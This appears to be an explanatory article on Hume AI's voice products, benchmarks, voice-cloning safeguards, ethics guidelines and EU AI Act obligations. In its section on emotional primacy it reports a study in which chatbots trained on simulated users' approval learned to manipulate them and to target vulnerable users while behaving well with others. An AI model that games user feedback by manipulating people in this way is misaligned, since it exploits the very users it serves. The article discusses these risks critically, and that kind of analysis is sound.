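Hume also had a commercial interest in the findings. Its researchers designed the tasks and recruited the raters through its own platform, and Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* offers laboratories custom evaluations on the same infrastructure. That business benefits if existing tests look inadequate and voice models look flawed. Blind rating and fixed scoring rules make it harder to favour a particular system, but Hume still influenced which weaknesses the benchmark tests for. An outside group could repeat the audio comparison with more scenarios of its own.

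Ayllon and colleagues argue against reducing a voice system to one score. No text-to-speech system ranked in the top five on all seven of their dimensions. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored highest for expressiveness, while the small open model Kokoro-82M scored highest for keeping a voice stable over long passages. Yet Hume has since promoted overall rankings. In October it announced that two new ElevenLabs models had entered its leaderboard "at 3rd and 4th of 38". The separate scores would be more useful to a buyer choosing a voice for audiobooks.

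### Hume's rivals in late 2026

By the time Hume closed EVI, its largest rivals had moved beyond strict turn-taking. OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT in July 2026 and released GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the model can listen and speak at the same time and hand harder reasoning to another model. Such a system can murmur agreement or stop mid-sentence, so it depends less on detecting exactly when the user has finished speaking, which took up much of EVI's response time.

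Google was strong in both conversation and text-to-speech, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS ranked first on Hume's leaderboard in September. ElevenLabs sold voices, transcription and complete agents. Sesame was already faster than EVI 3 in 2025.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, an outside ranking, reports both Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, and how often each agent completed its task. One version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had an Elo rating of 1046 and completed 74.6% of tasks, while ElevenLabs' agent was rated 937 but completed 90.5%. By the usual Elo formula, the Gemini agent would win about 65% of comparisons between the two, despite completing fewer tasks. Training a voice agent on preference or satisfaction alone may therefore not make it better at completing tasks.

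Hume no longer competes for these conversations, but it sells a version of EVI's tone-scoring step to companies that do. Their agents can use its Audio Decision API to check whether a caller sounds frustrated, for example. The API processes each question in 0.22 seconds on average, and each company decides what its agent does with the answer.

### Cloned voices and stored recordings

With voice design, a customer described an imaginary speaker and Hume's software created the voice. Users had made more than 200,000 such voices by July 2025, according to Plushcap's *Announcing EVI 3 API*. Voice cloning copied a real person's voice from about 30 seconds of audio. In Tom's Guide's *AI voice cloning is exploding*, Cowen said EVI 3 reproduced a speaker's personality as well as their sound, and demonstrated it with imitations of Ricky Gervais and Audrey Hepburn. The article does not mention whether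 Gervais or Hepburn's estate had agreed.

Hume at first refused to offer cloning because of the risk of misuse. Cowen said the company changed its mind after many people approached it with legitimate uses, such as dubbing, live translation and recreating their own voices for scripts. But a 30-second clip is easy to take from a podcast or social media video, and a criminal could use the cloned voice to phone a relative and ask for money.

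Cowen described safeguards that worked mainly after someone had made a clone. Hume analysed every conversation, estimated how likely it was to involve a scam or unauthorised impersonation, and could cut off the account. Its terms also required customers to follow The Hume Initiative's guidelines, which call for informed consent from the people a technology affects. In the interview Cowen did not describe any check before cloning. Requiring the voice's owner to read a random sentence aloud, for example, would stop many impersonations before the first call.

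Hume can stop voice cloning by cutting off an account only if the cloning runs on Hume's servers. A demonstration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows that TADA can also imitate a voice from a short recording. Hume can't monitor or disable a copy of TADA on someone else's computer.

Cowen warned in 2025 that a bad actor would probably have similar technology within six months. Hume's later tests support the general concern. In September 2026, it asked 11 models to copy 25 voices, and listeners rated how much each copy sounded like the original. Scores ranged from 2.91 out of 5 for ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 to 4.21 for VoxCPM2. The third- and fourth-ranked models, Fish Audio's s2-pro and Boson AI's Higgs Audio v3, were available to download. Refusing to sell voice cloning would not have kept it from determined criminals, but a cheap, easy service can still make it available to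 many more people.

Watermarking offers some protection after audio leaves a company's servers. Since July 2026, OpenAI has put an inaudible marker in supported GPT-Live audio and offered a public tool for detecting it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The tool helps someone who has a recording to check, but it helps much less when someone has just answered the phone, and it can't identify a fake from a model that adds no marker.

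EVI also stored recordings of real conversations. Businesses could retrieve complete transcripts with emotion data and reconstruct the full audio of any conversation, according to Hume AI's *Conversational AI with emotional intelligence*. This helps businesses investigate complaints, but it requires keeping sensitive material. The product page does not address whether Hume could train its models on the recordings. The promise to delete account data after the November shutdown covers the stored files, but deleting them would not undo any training already done on them. The people recorded were often customers of another business and may never have heard of Hume.

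## The Hume Initiative's guidelines, manipulation risks and the law

Cowen planned The Hume Initiative and Hume AI at the same time and became the nonprofit's executive director. In *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, 2022), he complained that most AI ethics documents state broad principles and leave it unclear who decides whether a product complies. If the principles became law, he said, that decision might fall to a judge who knew nothing about AI or emotion science. The Initiative would instead list the specific uses of empathic AI it supported, the conditions for each, and the uses it rejected.

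### The committee and its principles

An eleven-member ethics committee wrote the guidelines, according to The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI*. The committee included Cowen, Dacher Keltner, Taniya Mishra (formerly director of AI research at the emotion-recognition company Affectiva), the health law scholar Edward Dove, and Ben Bland, who chaired a working group on empathic AI at IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards.

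The members knew the field well, but some had ties to the company. Cowen ran Hume, and Keltner had published research with him. Kristen Mathews was a partner at Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised Hume on its Series A. Hume AI was also the Initiative's sole supporter in 2022. The committee was not an independent regulator, though these ties don't make its guidelines wrong.

The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* sets out six principles:

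- **Beneficence:** developers should deploy an empathic technology only if its benefits substantially outweigh its costs to individuals and society.
- **Emotional primacy:** the technology should serve people's emotional well-being and avoid treating emotion as a means to an end.
- **Scientific legitimacy:** rigorous research should support claims about what the technology can do and whom it helps.
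- **Inclusivity:** people from different groups should have access to the benefits without bearing extra costs.
- **Transparency:** people affected by the technology should have the information they need to make decisions about its use.
- **Consent:** developers should have the continuing, informed consent of the people affected.

The Initiative derives its other five principles from beneficence. It counts benefits and harms as gains and losses in well-being, so weighing them depends heavily on how developers measure well-being.

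### Measuring well-being

The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* defines well-being as the experience of living a good life, which includes emotional variety as well as happiness. People choose to watch horror films, for instance, so fear does not always reduce well-being. The Initiative advises developers to combine several measures, since none is perfect, and to run experiments before release. If a developer gives a new version to randomly chosen users and the old version to the rest, a difference in well-being between the groups is evidence that the new version caused it.

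The measures come in three tiers. The top tier includes reports of present emotion, mental health questionnaires and expressive behaviour such as laughter. The middle tier includes life satisfaction, sleep quality and career progress. The bottom tier includes user satisfaction, with a reminder that people can be satisfied with tobacco. Hume described EVI as optimised for "user satisfaction", one of the measures its ethics committee trusted least.

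Putting expression in the top tier was convenient for a company that sold expression measurement, but it is defensible because the Initiative wants averages across many users, checked against what people report. In Cowen's 2024 experiment, averaged expressions predicted feelings much better than one person's expression did.

The guidelines recommend more monitoring for applications with higher risk and more users. An application counts as high-risk if it operates in a high-risk area or if people use it for more than an hour a day on average. A low-risk application with fewer than 100 daily users needs only informed consent. A high-risk application with over a million daily users should track at least four measures in 10,000 randomly chosen users every day and publish anonymised results. Hume does not appear to have published well-being results of this kind for EVI.

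The guidelines support many uses, subject to conditions, in fields such as art, communication, education and health. For example, a teacher may use a model's output to give students constructive feedback but not to evaluate them, according to the draft VentureBeat saw in 2022. The list of uses the Initiative will never support is much shorter. It covers broad categories such as manipulation and deception, and its examples include psychological warfare, deepfakes and optimising for user engagement, according to AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*.

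### The argument for emotional primacy

Emotional primacy is the most distinctive of the six principles, and the ban on optimising for engagement follows from it. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. People's emotional behaviour contains information about when they are easy to influence, such as when they are tired, lonely or angry.
2. An AI that receives this information and pursues a goal will learn whatever patterns help it reach the goal.
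3. If the goal belongs to someone else, such as a seller who wants more purchases, some of those patterns will work against the user.
4. Unless the user's well-being is part of the goal, the AI has no reason to avoid them.
5. Developers should therefore let an AI detect emotional cues only when its objectives are aligned with well-being.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* provides experimental support for the learning step. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. The chatbots had only text to work from, and tone of voice could provide further clues.

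The conclusion is harder to establish, because an AI that can learn to exploit people will not always do so, and a company's goal often overlaps with its customers' interests. For example, an airline and most of its callers want short calls. A company might also pursue an ordinary commercial goal while testing for harm and blocking particular tactics. The Initiative's stricter rule makes most sense where the company cannot easily see which tactics its system has learned.

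Marketplace's *A tour of “emotionally intelligent” AI* gives the example of an assistant that detects that its user gets tired and irritated around 3 p.m. and mentions that Starbucks Frappuccinos are half price until 4. Bland told Marketplace that people are more vulnerable to unnecessary purchases in certain emotional states and at certain times of day.

The offer might be a favour if the user had asked to hear about cheap coffee. If Starbucks pays for each sale and the assistant has learned that tired people buy more, it is using the user's tiredness to make money for Starbucks. The user hears the same sentence in both cases, so there is good reason to regulate the assistant's objective as well as its wording.

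A developer could test for exploitation by making the offer at random times. If sales rose sharply when users were tired, and those users later reported more regret or worse sleep, that would be strong evidence. The Initiative's principle prohibits the paid version even without such evidence, because it names purchasing as a third-party objective. This makes the principle easy to apply, but it also means prohibiting some offers that tired people would welcome.

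AI companions are a more difficult case. Hume AI's *From cutting edge research to proven applications* promotes the company's voices for virtual companions with "a deeply authentic presence". Suppose a lonely user talks to one every evening and feels better afterwards. Engagement figures would look the same whether the user returned because the companion helped or because seeing friends had come to feel like too much effort.

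Optimising for well-being does not fully solve this, because comfort is part of well-being. The companion could score highly on the user's present emotions every evening while the user's friendships faded. The Initiative partly addresses the problem by advising developers to measure emotions days or weeks after use if they can. But its consent principle treats people as the best judges of whether a technology benefits them, and someone who depends on a companion may sincerely say that it does. A developer would also need to know about the rest of the user's life, such as how often they see other people.

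### Evidence on dependence

The most relevant experiment is a four-week trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also varied whether participants discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The trial did not test Hume's products.

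At first, the voice versions seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. This is evidence that a more expressive voice doesn't always make people more dependent.

Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether participants would have been better off without one.

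*Processed Empathy* (O'Driscoll and Dechant, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. Talking to a companion that is always available, agreeable and attentive relieves loneliness or anxiety, which encourages the user to return, and ordinary relationships begin to seem harder by comparison. The paper recommends that developers judge success by users' engagement with other people. It is a position paper with no new trial data, and it cites early research in which companions relieved loneliness in the short term about as well as human interaction did. That finding and the proposed cycle could both be true if short-term relief gradually replaces other company, but a four-week trial is too short to show whether this happens over several years.

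Bland has similar worries about games. He told Marketplace that a game that adjusts to how excited the player seems could become addictive or dull the player's emotions. Andrew McStay, who directs the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University, and Vian Bakir wrote about Hume's work with Anthropic in a guest post for Responsible AI. They list psychological dependency, deception and uncertainty about whose interests the AI serves among the risks of simulated empathy.

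McStay also doubts that emotion-reading systems work as well as their sellers claim. Even so, a system can exploit users without correctly identifying their feelings, by responding to a certain tone with replies that have brought people back before.

### Who enforces the guidelines?

In 2022 Cowen told VentureBeat that the guidelines were "concrete and enforceable" and that anyone using Hume's data or models had to commit to following them. Hume AI's documentation also required this of all commercial applications built on its APIs. In 2024 Cowen told AOL that Hume allowed developers to deploy applications only if they were listed as supported uses.

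Mike Cook, the AI researcher who had complained about how little Hume had released, found the wording vague and "performatively phrased". He argued that people who already think manipulation is wrong will agree to avoid it, while people who don't care will find a way to justify what they are doing. VentureBeat raised the wider problem of ethics washing, in which a company exaggerates its concern for ethics to improve its image.

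Cook's criticism applies better to some rules than to others. The word "manipulation" leaves much open to interpretation. The classroom rule is much clearer, since a school that grades students on their expressions plainly breaks it. The rule against optimising for engagement is also much clearer, provided that someone can inspect what a customer's system optimises.

A customer could easily accept Hume's current contract without learning of these rules. Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 5 October, does not name the Initiative or prohibit optimising for engagement. It does forbid actions that risk harm to others, and it incorporates any additional guidelines that Hume posts for the service. In June 2026, Hume's documentation index still listed the page requiring compliance with the Initiative's guidelines. If that page remains posted, the requirement may still be binding.

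Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is more specific about some harms. It prohibits impersonation without permission and content that encourages self-harm, and it requires customers to disclose when they are using AI agents. It does not mention the Initiative and has no rule about engagement, so a companion app could comply with the policy and still optimise for longer conversations.

Other parts of the terms fit poorly with the principles. The principle of scientific legitimacy calls for outside scrutiny, but customers may not publish benchmarks or performance information about Hume's service, which makes that scrutiny more difficult. Hume also takes a perpetual licence to train its products on customers' data and leaves customers to obtain any necessary consent from the people recorded.

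Hume can enforce the guidelines because it can suspend or close any account at its own discretion. It does not appear to have announced refusing or removing any customer for breaking them. It may have done so privately, as companies often do, but outsiders have only Cowen's word that the system worked.

There is also no public sign that the Initiative has ruled on a new use or appointed a new member since Cowen left for Google in January 2026. Its committee page still lists him as Hume's chief executive. Inactivity would matter because the Initiative promised to update its guidelines as new applications appeared, and Hume has since begun selling training data and evaluation to AI laboratories.

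### The EU AI Act and the call centre

The EU AI Act is enforced by authorities that Hume does not control. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the face or voice. This definition excludes software that scores only a transcript, because words are not biometric data.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break this ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the European Commission's guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. An employer might be allowed to monitor construction workers' stress to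 prevent accidents, but not office workers' stress in general.

Suppose a call centre in France uses software to detect anger in callers' voices and transfer angry callers to experienced staff. The workplace ban does not apply, because the callers are not workers. The software is still an emotion recognition system, which the Act generally classes as high-risk. Its supplier must, among other things, manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight, and the call centre must tell callers it is using the system.

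The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties and the duty to inform people. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone the high-risk duties for uses like this one to December 2027. The workplace ban was already in force.

The ban applies if a manager uses the same software on the employee's side of the call and includes the anger scores in a performance review. The reporter Lisa Bannon found that Cox Communications and Teleperformance use AI to score the empathy of call-centre agents and use the results in performance reviews. A recording contains both voices, so a call centre that may lawfully score its customers needs safeguards to avoid scoring its staff as well.

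The ban also covers recruitment. Hume AI promotes its expression measurements for this use and for coaching sales teams. An employer in the EU that used voice scores to infer a candidate's anxiety would probably be breaking the law, even if Hume's contract allowed it.

McStay told AOL that a manager might get around the ban by disciplining an employee because the software rates them as *sounding* grumpy, as long as nobody infers that they *are* grumpy. This distinction is very close to Hume's position that its scores are not direct inferences about feelings.

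The Act exempts the mere detection of obvious expressions, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless someone uses them to identify or infer an emotion. Software that reports only that an employee spoke loudly would probably be exempt. But "grumpy" names an emotion, and the software has to interpret the voice to arrive at it. A regulator would therefore have good grounds to treat a grumpiness score as emotion recognition, even if it has a different label on the dashboard.

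But the manager could reply that the employee's feelings are irrelevant, because customers dislike a grumpy voice and a pleasant tone is part of the job. Employers demanded this long before AI. If a court accepted the reply, a company could score every employee's tone all day without claiming to know what anyone felt. Employees would face much the same surveillance as under a system that the Act clearly bans, and the same risk that software would misjudge an accent or disability.

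The Act also only partly addresses the coffee and companion cases. It treats fatigue as a physical state, so an assistant that detects only tiredness is not an emotion recognition system, although one that also detects irritation is. The Act separately bans manipulative AI, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and offering someone a discounted Frappuccino is unlikely to meet that threshold. Dependence on a companion might meet it, but a regulator would have to show that manipulative or deceptive techniques had distorted the user's behaviour and caused the harm.

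Cowen has argued that blanket bans could stop researchers from learning whether emotional AI helps or harms people, according to an AI-generated summary of an interview, TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*. This is a reasonable worry about a total ban, but the EU's ban is limited to workplaces and education. A company that sells a voice companion to adults at home can still measure their emotions and run the kind of long-term well-being study that the Initiative recommended.
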